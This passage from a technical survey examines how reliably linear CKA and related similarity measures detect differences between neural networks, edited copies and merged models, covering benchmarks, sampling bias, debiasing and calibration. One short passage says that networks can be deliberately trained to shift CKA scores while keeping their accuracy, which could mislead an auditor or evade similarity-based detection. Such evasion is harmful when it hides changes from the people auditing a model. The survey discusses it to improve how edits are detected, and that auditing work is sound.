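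The usual reply is that probing accuracy still falls. If the small components held only noise, accuracy should have stayed at 80%, but it dropped to 63%. The deleted directions therefore carried information about sentiment, yet linear CKA measured a smaller difference after the deletion than after a change of seed. This is a good answer to the objection that a similarity score ought to ignore small components, but a weaker answer to the objection that the test is artificial, because accuracy fell gradually. Deleting more than half of the components lowered accuracy by only five points, so the result reflects the combined loss of hundreds of directions that each mattered little.

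*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) gives better evidence that variance is a poor guide to usefulness, because it tests which directions a network's own later layers need. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues used a linear map to join, or "stitch", the lower part of one trained image network to the upper part of another, then limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. One version of the map reproduced the second network's activations as closely as that number of dimensions allowed. Another version, which could keep whichever dimensions helped the joined network classify images, gave clearly higher accuracy. The directions that the later layers needed were therefore not simply the ones with the most variance. The experiment used only convolutional networks, so the effect may not be as strong in Transformers.

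### High scores between networks that learned different things

Davari and colleagues tested how well a high linear CKA score indicates what a layer has learned. They compared three convolutional networks: one trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, one that had memorised the same images with random labels, and one that was untrained. In the early layers, linear CKA between the first network and each of the other two was fairly high across five seeds. But the filters in the first two layers looked drastically different, and linear probes confirmed that the features were not equally useful.

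How the filters look is weak evidence, since quite different filters can preserve the same relations between images. A random layer close to the input still passes on much of the images' structure, so the high scores may describe the geometry fairly. But the experiment weakens the common inference that a high score shows an edit preserved what a layer learned in training. If an untrained layer scores high against a trained one, a high score in an early layer can't be strong evidence for that conclusion.

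Csiszárik and colleagues also cite a result from continual learning, where a network learns one task after another. Mirzadeh and colleagues had observed that CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically. The damage came from further training, as it would in a fine-tuned model, rather than from deliberate deletion.

### Low scores with accuracy intact

Davari and colleagues also tested for false alarms, starting with synthetic data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other. The points kept their relative positions within each cube, and the two groups remained separate, but linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2. Their theorem on moving a subset of inputs gives a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement.

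CKA fell in the same way with the nonlinear RBF kernel, which scores two inputs by their distance, unless the kernel's adjustable width was very small. At that width, CKA responds only to very local relations, and Kornblith and colleagues had already found this setting less informative in their original work.

They then took real activations for 10,000 training images from the last layer before the output of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and shifted the activations of a group of images without crossing the boundaries between classes. Linear CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped to around zero, although a single linear classifier could still classify both sets with more than 90% accuracy.

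In those tests the experimenters moved the points themselves. Davari and colleagues also trained whole networks to change their CKA maps while keeping their outputs. A CKA map is the grid of scores between every pair of layers in one network, and researchers had been using such maps to draw conclusions about architecture. These are the results for linear CKA on CIFAR-10:

| Version of the network | Test accuracy |
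|---|---|
| Original | 85.9% |
| First and last layers made similar | 85.4% |
| All layers made similar | 85.5% |
| All layers made dissimilar | 85.4% |

They could even give the map the outline of a Christmas tree or a sword, with accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. They also retrained wide ResNet-34 networks, whose maps had a block pattern that earlier work had considered characteristic of large networks. The retrained networks had nearly the same map as a narrow one, and their accuracy was 93.2% to 94.1%, compared with 93.7% to 93.9% before.

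In the network whose layers had all been made similar, they found that the representations of some images from a single class had moved far from all the others. The theorem describes this kind of shift, but the training was not specifically designed to produce it.

The experiment by Csiszárik and colleagues is closer to comparing a model with its edited copy. They stitched a trained ResNet to itself with a linear map that started as the identity, so it initially changed nothing. Then they trained the map to lower the CKA between the activations on either side of it while preserving the network's performance. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. Pairs of ResNets trained from different seeds had an average CKA of 0.92 after stitching. CKA can therefore be lower between a network and a working version of itself than between two separately trained networks.

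Researchers deliberately produced all of these low scores, so the scores show what can happen but not how often it does. In one partial exception, Csiszárik and colleagues trained an ordinary stitch between two networks, with no CKA term in the loss, and saw CKA decline as the joined network got better at its task.

The deliberate cases matter more when an auditor receives a model from someone with a stake in the result, who may try to mislead the auditor, than when an engineer checks her own merge. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution when the procedure used to produce a model is unknown, as with many openly released models. Csiszárik and colleagues note that their findings could help someone evade detection based on similarity.

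Unchanged accuracy also can't prove that a network still does the same thing on every input, since a targeted edit is supposed to leave average accuracy alone. When accuracy drops from 85.9% to 85.4%, many more than 0.5% of the answers may have changed, because new correct answers offset new errors. Some of the low scores may therefore have accompanied real changes in behaviour, although training the network to reproduce its old outputs makes large changes less likely.

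### Ranking many models against their behaviour

A single deletion test would not be conclusive, so Ding and colleagues built a set of benchmarks with 30,480 examples. For each benchmark, they gathered representations that differed in a controlled way, such as in layer depth or random seed, and used the best-performing one as the reference. They ranked the others by distance from the reference and by gap in performance. They then measured the agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

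| What differs | Performance measured by | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | HANS, misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
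| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet: seed and layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet: seed and layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| ResNet: seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

They could not compute PWCCA for the image networks, because these had more neurons than inputs.

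Linear CKA narrowly leads when the layers differ in depth, a coarse difference of the kind it became known for detecting. It does worse than Procrustes distance and PWCCA when components are deleted. In the last layer of BERT, the gap is wider than the table's average, with CKA at 0.766, Procrustes distance at 0.932 and PWCCA at 0.955. The benchmark mixes ten seeds, and CKA assigns larger distances to differences between seeds than to deletions, so the deletions are hard to detect.

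The HANS benchmark is the most relevant to edited models because its hundred models all come from one pretrained BERT. All were fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and they differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on HANS pairs that share words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. This variation in one narrow behaviour arose naturally, without artificial deletion.

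All three measures detected some of that variation even though Ding and colleagues computed them only on ordinary sentence pairs, so a score can evidently reflect a difference that its inputs don't test for. Linear CKA did as well as the others in layers 6 and 7, where its correlation was 0.64 to 0.66. In the last layer its correlation was only 0.19, compared with 0.47 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for PWCCA, so CKA on that layer alone would have revealed little about which models the trick worked on. Resampling the models showed that CKA's deficit in layers 8 to 12 was statistically significant.

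When the differences came from ordinary fine-tuning, CKA still trailed the other two measures by about 0.1 on average, nearly as much as in the benchmark with deleted components. This result is probably the best answer to the objection that deletion is artificial.

No measure did well when both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seed varied, or on corrupted images. For linear CKA, the correlations on the 19 types of image corruption ranged from −0.145 to 0.161, about what one would expect from noise. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in these sets than on HANS, and that two sources of random variation may be harder to handle than one. A more basic difficulty is that a distance sums up every difference between two models, while each stress test measures only one behaviour. They expected correlations well below 1 for that reason.

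Overall, they recommended Procrustes distance, which never outperformed the other measures by much but was usually close to the best. That recommendation was influential, and Davari and colleagues repeated it a year later.

### A wider contest

The ReSi benchmark, which Klabunde and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, took the same idea much further. It applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets, covering graphs, language and images. Two of its six tests check a measure against the models' predictions:

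- Accuracy difference: do models with less similar representations differ more in accuracy?
- Output difference: do they differ more in their outputs on individual inputs?

The other four rely on how the experimenters made the models:

- Label randomisation: can the measure separate models that learned true labels from models that learned partly or wholly random ones?
- Shortcuts: can it separate models according to how far they could rely on a planted feature that gives away the answer?
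- Augmentation: can it separate models that saw different amounts of altered training data?
- Layer order: does similarity decrease as layers get further apart?

Linear CKA ranked first for language but not for images or graphs, and no measure was best throughout. Jaccard similarity, which counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations, was best for images. The table shows example results from the first five tests for BERT on film reviews and ResNet18 on a subset of ImageNet. The first two rows are rank correlations, and in the other three, 1 means the groups are perfectly separated.

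| Test | BERT: CKA | BERT: Procrustes | BERT: Jaccard | ResNet18: CKA | ResNet18: Procrustes | ResNet18: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Output difference | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Label randomisation | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
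| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The top row confirms the discouraging part of the 2021 results. Among models that differ only in their seed, none of these measures predicts differences in accuracy well, at least for BERT. They are better at predicting how much the models' outputs differ. Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many inputs, so the failure in the 2021 stress tests may be partly due to using accuracy as the criterion.

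The preference for Procrustes distance over CKA has not held up as a general rule. Procrustes distance usually ranked in the top half of the 24 measures, but CKA beat it in language and, for each network in the table, on every test except shortcuts. PWCCA fared worse. Although it had the highest correlation on two of the language benchmarks in 2021, its correlation with output difference on BERT in ReSi was −0.32, so it tended to rate models as more alike when their outputs differed more. The ranking of measures evidently depends on the kind of difference tested, and the deletion tests favoured PWCCA.

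The shortcut test comes closest to testing a targeted difference, because its groups of models differ in how much they could rely on one planted feature. On ResNet18, all three measures separated the groups perfectly. On BERT, linear CKA scored 0.38, the lowest of the three, although it ranks first overall on language. This is one model on one dataset, but it is a reason not to rely on average rank when choosing a measure to detect narrow changes.

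ReSi provides limited evidence about edits because it uses only the last layer, where CKA did worst on HANS, and because it compares models from different training runs. Every score therefore includes random variation that an edited copy would not have.

### Swapping out a layer

A more recent experiment does compare networks with altered copies of themselves. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) mainly wanted to show that statistics computed from a network's weights alone don't predict how well it performs. They replaced the weights of one layer at a time and left the rest of the trained network unchanged. They either "re-initialised" the layer, returning it to the random values it had before training, or "re-randomised" it, drawing new random values from the same distribution.

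Re-initialising a layer and re-randomising it had very different effects on accuracy, though both replace what the layer had learned with untrained random numbers. The experiment used 100 small networks with five hidden layers, trained to recognise handwritten digits with an average accuracy of 96.8%. Re-initialising the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The drop was about six points for the second layer, seven for the output layer and 40 for the first layer. Re-randomising any layer lowered accuracy by about 87 points, to the level of random guessing.

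In this test, a good measure should find the re-initialised layer much closer to the original than the re-randomised one. Linear CKA did, but none of the weight statistics could separate the two conditions.

However, Mason-Williams and colleagues report that linear CKA predicted accuracy less well than two other measures, with weaker correlations and larger prediction errors. Like linear CKA, both measures use the outputs of the altered layer, not the network's final answers. Activation disagreement is the share of cases in which a neuron is active in one version of the layer and inactive in the other. Its average rank correlation with accuracy was −0.78, so more disagreement went with lower accuracy. Jensen–Shannon divergence treats each layer output as a probability distribution and measures how much the two versions' distributions differ.

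This is likely because both measures compare each neuron with the same neuron in the altered copy, while linear CKA ignores rotations and so discards that match. A further experiment fits this explanation. The team gave the re-randomised weights the signs of the re-initialised ones and kept their new magnitudes. The signs largely determine which neurons are active for a given input. With the signs restored, the layer's activations moved closer to the original's and accuracy recovered somewhat.

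The result partly supports the early critics, since linear CKA is informative about damage but less so than simpler alternatives. However, the experiment hardly tests whether the measures can detect small differences. Replacing every weight in a layer is a far bigger intervention than changing one fact, and the measures mostly had to distinguish networks that still worked from networks reduced to guessing.

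## How inputs and sample size limit what can be detected

A layer that fails completely on 1% of a large set of inputs can still have a linear CKA of 0.98 with the original. Two tables of unrelated random numbers can also have a linear CKA of 0.98 with each other if each has 80 rows and 4,096 columns. The score depends on which inputs the evaluator runs and how many, so 0.98 means little without the scores for unrelated data and harmless changes under the same conditions.

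### Unrelated data can score close to 1

The random-number case follows from an approximation that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, take from earlier statistical work. For $n$ inputs and two independent random matrices with $p_1$ and $p_2$ columns, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{p_1+n+1}}\;\sqrt{\frac{p_2}{p_2+n+1}}.$$

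| Inputs | Expected CKA between unrelated random layers of 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.89 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

This happens because each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix compares an input with itself, so it is positive in both matrices and adds to the numerator even if nothing else matches. When neurons far outnumber inputs, the random off-diagonal entries are small compared with the diagonal ones, so both matrices are roughly multiples of the identity matrix.

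Murphy and colleagues compared a fixed 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with others with 10 to 250,000 columns. Standard CKA depended heavily on the number of columns. They then compared two image networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same photographs. Standard CKA was high even when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. For MEG (magnetic) recordings, it was equally high whether or not each photograph was paired with its own recording. It therefore gave no evidence that the networks and brains responded alike to particular photographs.

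Real activations usually inflate the score less than random numbers do, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The effect can be calculated for any pair of representations. Averaging a centered Gram matrix $L$ over every possible reordering of the inputs gives $\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,L}{n-1}H$, where $H$ is the centering matrix. Putting this into the CKA formula gives the average score after shuffling:

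$$b=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}.$$

The participation ratios here come from the same $n$ inputs. If both are 25, the average CKA after shuffling is 0.05 with 500 inputs and 0.25 with 101. For the toy layer with four inputs, the average is 0.40, and one shuffle in six gives the same 0.97 as the unshuffled data.

### Too few inputs also hide edits

Nobody needs a baseline to know that an edited model is related to its original, so this bias might seem irrelevant to edits. But the diagonal also props up the scores of edited copies. Suppose an edit replaces a share $t$ of the variance in every direction with unrelated values, and leaves the overall spread of variances as it was. The expected score is then roughly

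$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx 1-t(1-b).$$

With $t = 0.1$, the same edit scores about 0.905 when the shuffled average is 0.05 and 0.989 when it is 0.89. Using too few inputs therefore narrows the range of scores, and a substantial change can look trivial.

Debiased CKA removes most of this effect. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, write out the steps. First set the diagonals of the uncentered Gram matrices to zero. Then replace each off-diagonal entry with

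$$K^U_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{\sum_\ell K_{i\ell}}{n-2}-\frac{\sum_k K_{kj}}{n-2}+\frac{\sum_{k,\ell}K_{k\ell}}{(n-1)(n-2)},$$

keep the diagonal at zero, and take the cosine between the two resulting tables. The altered denominators correct the centering for the missing diagonal. Scores can now range from −1 to 1, and unrelated data score about 0. In the experiments by Murphy and colleagues, debiased CKA was about zero for random and shuffled recordings, and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI brain scans. In the edit example, it would be about 0.90 at either sample size.

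Debiasing takes little computation, so there is little reason to skip it when inputs are scarce. But it doesn't make CKA more sensitive to low-variance directions, and when a change affects only a few inputs, the unaffected ones still dilute its effect on the score.

### Noise can push the score either way

Wang and colleagues compared a language model's activations for 1,024 image captions with an image model's activations for the matching pictures. Averaging the language model's activations over the tokens it generated gave a higher similarity score than using any single token. To check that averaging didn't raise the score simply by reducing noise, they added random noise to the averaged activations and, separately, shuffled the pairing of captions and pictures.

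Both manipulations should remove real agreement, but the team reports that both raised standard CKA. Debiased CKA didn't show this false increase. Noise raises standard CKA because it spreads variance over more directions, which raises the participation ratio. By the formula for the shuffled average, a higher participation ratio raises the score that unrelated data would get.

Noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes a case where two networks share the same signal but one has strong noise in extra dimensions. Noise can have either effect because, as it grows, the noisy Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the centering matrix, and standard CKA approaches $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X/(n-1)}$, where $\mathrm{PR}_X$ is the participation ratio of the other network's representation and $n$ is the number of inputs. Noise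 therefore raises CKA for unrelated representations, which start below this value, and lowers it for an edited copy, which starts near 1. With a participation ratio of 25 and only 101 inputs, CKA approaches 0.50 in both cases.

Debiasing removes the upward bias but not the drop in similarity, because the noise still adds variance that the original network lacks. A regression can help distinguish added noise from lost information. In the same paper's example, a linear map from the noisy network to the clean one still fits perfectly, because the noisy network keeps all of the signal. A linear map from the clean network to the noisy one explains only about $k/P$ of the variance, where $k$ is the number of signal dimensions and $P$ is the number of inputs. This test needs many more inputs than neurons, because otherwise a linear map can fit almost anything.

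### Calibrating against shuffled data

Debiased CKA corrects only CKA, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proposes a correction that works for any similarity measure. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, from 2024, is that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between image models and language models. Much of the evidence for it was that raw similarity scores increased with model size.

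Model size alone can raise similarity scores in two ways. With a fixed number of inputs, wider layers have a higher baseline score. For CKA, this baseline grows roughly in proportion to the layer width divided by the number of inputs. Deeper models also provide more layer pairs to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the maximum score tends to be higher for the deeper models even if no pair is really related.

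The correction shuffles the rows of one representation $K$ times (here $K$ is a count) and recomputes the score each time. The observed score joins the shuffled ones in a single ranked list. At a significance level of 5% with 999 shuffles, the critical value is the 950th smallest of the 1,000 scores. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\ge\text{observed score}\}}{K+1}.$$

A score below the critical value becomes 0, and the method rescales the rest so that a perfect match stays at 1. If the critical value is 0.90 and the rescaling is linear, a raw score of 0.98 becomes 0.80. When researchers report the highest-scoring layer pair, they must run the same search on each shuffled dataset, so that they compare the highest real score with the highest shuffled scores.

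After calibration, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA. Agreement between image and language models about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained significant, but agreement about the distances between those neighbours did not. Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. For unrelated data, the expected share of common neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ here is the number of neighbours counted. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%. Procrustes distance has the same width problem as CKA, so it also needs a baseline.

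This calibration can't separate harmless edits from disastrous ones, because its null hypothesis is that the two representations are unrelated. Almost any edited copy is similar enough to the original that the test rejects this hypothesis with the smallest possible p-value. The ranking procedure is still useful, because it would work equally well with harmless edits in place of shuffled data. The warning about searching also applies to low scores. Someone who reports the lowest score among 48 layers as evidence of damage should compare it with the lowest of 48 layers in each harmless copy.

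### Dropping the normalisation

Another approach is to choose a quantity that is easier to estimate. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, analyse the distance between two centered Gram matrices instead of the cosine between them. With each table divided by its number of neurons, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ now an average over pairs of inputs,

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\langle K,K\rangle+\langle L,L\rangle-2\langle K,L\rangle.$$

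This measure uses the same three quantities as CKA but adds and subtracts them instead of dividing. Each quantity has an unbiased estimator, which leaves out every term that pairs an input or a neuron with itself. Adding and subtracting these estimators in the same way therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the whole measure.

CKA has no unbiased estimator based on a finite random sample of neurons. Suppose all neurons in one network are of type A, while a proportion $q$ of those in the other are type A and the rest are an unrelated type B. The true CKA is then $q/\sqrt{2q^2-2q+1}$. The expected value of any estimate from a finite random sample of neurons is a polynomial in $q$, but the true CKA is not, so no estimator can be right on average for every $q$. Even "debiased" CKA is slightly biased, because it is a ratio of unbiased estimates, and such ratios are generally biased.

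The division also adds random error because CKA must estimate both norms as well as the inner product, and with few samples the errors in these estimates combine. Xiong and colleagues ranked four image networks and six sets of recordings from monkeys' brains by their similarity to one another. Rankings from small samples were closer to the full-data rankings with Centered Kernel Distance than with CKA, especially when the samples were very small.

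For $M$ inputs and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ sampled neurons, let $\epsilon = 1/M+1/N_X+1/N_Y$. Their main theorem bounds the variance of the estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CKD}}{}^2\big)<C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon+\epsilon^2\right).$$

The constant $C$ depends on how extreme individual activations can be. The rate doesn't depend on the complexity of the input space, so estimating the distance on natural images need not take far more samples than on simple patterns. The bound tightens as the two representations become more alike. Quadrupling both inputs and neurons halves the bound on the typical error when the representations clearly differ. When they are nearly identical, as an edited copy and its original usually are, it divides the bound by about four.

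Xiong and colleagues recommend sampling about as many neurons as inputs, because adding more of only one eventually stops helping. That advice is mainly for neuroscientists, who can record only some neurons. Anyone with both models can read every neuron in a layer, and the theorem's assumption that the two sets of neurons are independent samples doesn't fit an edited copy. Xiong and colleagues also warn that bootstrapping, the usual way to get error bars by resampling the data, is unreliable when the distance is close to zero, as it is for most small edits.

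The paper that introduces Centered Kernel Distance doesn't claim that the measure is better overall, and it notes that the measure changes when activations are only rescaled. That may be an advantage when comparing a network with an edited copy, since a change of scale is a real change. But Centered Kernel Distance still ignores rotations and gives low-variance directions little weight. It reduces the error in the estimate without making the underlying comparison much more sensitive to a targeted edit.

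### Broad input sets mostly measure categories

More inputs reduce sampling error, but they don't help if the inputs don't reveal the difference being measured. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026), a paper based on winning entries to a challenge at the ICLR conference, argues that CKA mixes similarity in how models represent categories with similarity in how they represent individual images. On a broad set of images, the category part dominates. The most similar models were the smallest in the pool, which the paper attributes to their having little capacity beyond the category structure that any competent classifier learns. When all the images were of dog breeds, that shared structure was gone and differences between architectures became visible.

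As an invented example, suppose the images come from ten categories. Differences between category averages account for 60% of a layer's variance, spread evenly over nine directions, and differences within categories account for the other 40%, spread evenly over 100 other directions. The squared variances sum to $0.6^2/9 = 0.04$ between categories and $0.4^2/100 = 0.0016$ within them. If an edit replaces the differences within categories with noise of equal variance, linear CKA between the original and edited layers on a large sample is $0.04/0.0416$, or about 0.96. The edited layer's activations still separate dogs from cars, but they no longer contain the information needed to distinguish one dog from another. Debiased CKA computed only on dog images would be about zero.

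In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets to measure how much similarity scores vary with the inputs. The same two models could score quite differently on different datasets. Scores varied most for pairs with moderate average similarity and least for pairs at either extreme. Edited copies usually score near 1, where scores have little room to vary, and none of the 23 datasets was chosen to reveal a known edit. The low variation at the extremes is therefore weak evidence that the choice of inputs matters little for detecting edits.

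Ciernik and colleagues found that a local version of CKA, with a narrow RBF kernel, showed similar trends to linear CKA, although a measure based only on close neighbours might be expected to depend more on the choice of images. Making the kernel more local therefore doesn't remove the need to choose suitable inputs.

They also found that a diverse subset of 10,000 images was enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet. This is useful for overall comparisons, but an edit that affects one input in 1,000 would affect only about ten of those images. Even a very accurate estimate could therefore provide almost no information about the edit.

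### Comparing an edit with harmless changes

Anyone checking an edit should therefore measure similarity on the inputs the edit targeted separately from the rest, and compare any drop in similarity with the drop from harmless changes of similar size.

Suppose someone edits a language model to change its answer about who runs a company. They also make 19 control copies by using the same method, with the same size of weight change, to reinforce answers the model already gives. Behavioural tests confirm that the controls still answer as before. The table gives invented debiased CKA scores for one layer, comparing each edited model with the original.

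| Prompts | Edited model | Median control | Lowest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 mixed, with 100 about the company's head and 100 about related facts | 0.9952 | 0.9960 | 0.9945 |
| 9,800 unrelated | 0.9960 | 0.9960 | 0.9945 |
| 500 about the company's head | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| 500 about related facts | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.992 |

On the mixed prompts, the edited model is well within the range of the controls, so an evaluator who saw only that row would conclude that the edit did nothing unusual. On prompts about the company's head, the drop is about 15 times the median control's, which is expected because the edit was supposed to change those answers. The last row is worrying because the edit was supposed to leave related facts alone, yet the drop is nearly four times the median control's. The evaluator should now check the model's answers to questions about related facts.

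With 19 controls, an edited model that scores below all of them has a p-value of $1/20$, by the same ranking formula as before. When every copy gets the same prompts, much of the sampling error is shared and cancels out of the comparison.

Random weight changes of the same size as the edit are an easy control to make, but they spread over many directions and may disturb the activations less than a real edit would, so even a benign edit could look alarming by comparison. They aren't always harmless either, since the random vectors in the CLIP experiments slightly lowered accuracy on the target tasks. Using the same editing method to make an inconsequential change gives a fairer comparison but takes more work. The deletion experiments used the difference between training seeds as their threshold, which would be too lenient here.

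Scoring the target prompts alone can also miss a change, because centering removes any shift that they all share. An edit could plausibly move the activations for all 500 prompts about one person by nearly the same vector, and the score on those prompts would then stay close to 1. Adding an equal number of unrelated prompts makes the shift detectable, and so does measuring how far the target prompts' average activation moved.

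## Merged models compared with their parents

Before merging models, researchers use similarity measures to compare the parents and judge whether the merge will work. Afterwards, they compare the merged model with each parent to judge what it kept. The best test of linear CKA would score the same merged model with CKA and a finer measure, then check both scores against the model's behaviour. Most of the published evidence is less direct. The closest study applies CKA and two other measures to the parents, and most of the others either score the merged model with CKA alone or don't score it at all.

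### Translation models that merge in one direction only

In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen-2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. They trained each copy on roughly 5 to 10 million sentence pairs to translate in one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They then merged the four models that translate into English and, separately, the four that translate from English. The table gives chrF scores, which measure how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation (higher is better), and each parent's average last-layer CKA with the other three in its merge.

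| | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, chrF | 32.1 | 22.9 |
| Parents on their own languages, chrF | 58.5 | 51.6 |
| Best merged model, chrF | 48.5 | 23.7 |
| CKA between parents, text to translate | 0.43–0.62 | 0.95–0.97 |
| CKA between parents, translated text | 0.78–0.89 | 0.10–0.25 |

The merged models kept much of what their parents had learned about translating into English, but almost none of what they had learned about translating from English. When translating from English, the models produced by three of the four merging methods did worse than the original model.

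Gain and colleagues also compared the parents neuron by neuron. For each neuron in a layer's feed-forward block, they recorded the share of tokens on which it was active, then took the cosine between two models' lists of shares. This measure, which they call neuron usage alignment, was typically above 0.98 in the middle and upper layers, including for models that merged badly. Principal angles, which measure how far apart the main directions of two representations point, showed substantial divergence in the upper layers on the translated text, in line with CKA.

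Only the neuron-level measure, therefore, failed to detect the difference. The shares it compares are all positive, so their cosine is high even for unrelated models. If every neuron's share were a random number between 0.3 and 0.6, two independent lists would have a cosine of about 0.96. The measure also ignores which tokens activate a neuron. If a neuron were active on half of the tokens in one model and on the other half in a second model, the measure would treat it as identical in both.

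Linear CKA did detect the difference, but the result depended on which text the researchers measured. On the text to translate, CKA was much higher for the merge that failed than for the one that mostly worked, so someone who had measured only that text would have predicted the opposite outcome. Gain and colleagues attribute the failure to the translated side, which is plausible because the model produces its output there. Averaging over layers would also have hidden the problem, since the mean CKA over layers 28 to 36 was 0.80 for translated text in the failing direction.

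To find where the damage was, Gain and colleagues also took the best merged model for translating from English and replaced its final layers with those of the parent model for the target language.

| Layers replaced | chrF |
|---|---|
| None | 23.7 |
| Last one | 26.7 |
| Last three | 32.9 |
| Last five | 36.4 |
| Five random earlier layers | 25.0 |

Nearly all of the drop in CKA on the translated text came between layers 35 and 36, where it fell from 0.69–0.89 to 0.10–0.25. If most of the incompatibility lay in layer 36, the last layer, replacing it should have recovered most of the loss, but it recovered only 3 of 28 points. The CKA drop correctly indicated the late layers but overstated the role of the last one. The replacement layer receives inputs from merged layers it never trained with, which may limit the recovery.

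The drop may also be exaggerated by where the activations are read. Widely used software for running these models returns the last layer's activations only after a final normalisation step, which can shrink a few dominant directions and so expose differences that already existed in earlier layers.

This is good evidence that linear CKA can detect a large divergence that matters for merging. It is only weak evidence about whether CKA can detect small edits, because training on millions of examples changed every weight in these models.

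### The same CKA before good and bad merges

When the parents were trained from different random initial weights, CKA between them can't show whether averaging their weights will work, because averaging depends on the order of neurons and CKA ignores it. Suppose one parent has two neurons that compute $u$ and $v$, and the other has the same neurons in reverse order. Linear CKA between them is 1. If the neurons are linear, averaging the weights produces two neurons that both compute $(u+v)/2$, so the merged layer loses the difference between $u$ and $v$. Comparing the merged layer with either parent does detect this change, since CKA falls to 0.71 if $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

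Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) designed the merging method in *C²M³* to avoid this problem. The method reorders every parent's neurons to match a common order, adjusts the following layers so that each parent still computes the same function, and then averages the weights. They compared the representations of five double-width ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 before and after the reordering. CKA between the networks stayed exactly the same, because it doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, while the Euclidean distance between their activations fell significantly. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the same analysis.

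The reordering matters a great deal for the merged network. These are the test accuracies that Crisostomi and colleagues report after merging five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% |
| Reordering, then averaging | 40% |
| Reordering, averaging, and correcting the activations' mean and variance | 69% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. CKA between the parents is identical in all three cases because reordering can't change it and the correction affects only the merged network. For parents of this kind, a high CKA may show that a good merge exists, but it doesn't show whether a particular averaging procedure will find it.

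The problem mostly disappears when the parents are fine-tuned copies of one model. In a small experiment with ten networks that started from the same weights, the C²M³ procedure quickly converged on leaving every neuron in place. Most language model merges combine such copies, so researchers can measure the distance between the parents' activations directly.

### Comparing the merged model itself

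In *RegMean++*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025) do compare merged models with their parents. They started from RegMean, an earlier method that chooses each merged linear layer by regression. Let $X_i$ be the inputs that a layer of parent $i$ receives on that parent's own task, and $W_i$ the layer's weights. Apart from a regularisation term, RegMean looks for the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert X_iW-X_iW_i\rVert_F^2,$$

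and the solution is

$$W_M=\Big(\sum_i G_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i G_iW_i,\qquad G_i=X_i^\top X_i.$$

The merged layer should then give roughly the output that each parent's layer would have given. In the finished model, however, its inputs come from other merged layers and differ from the $X_i$ used in the regression.

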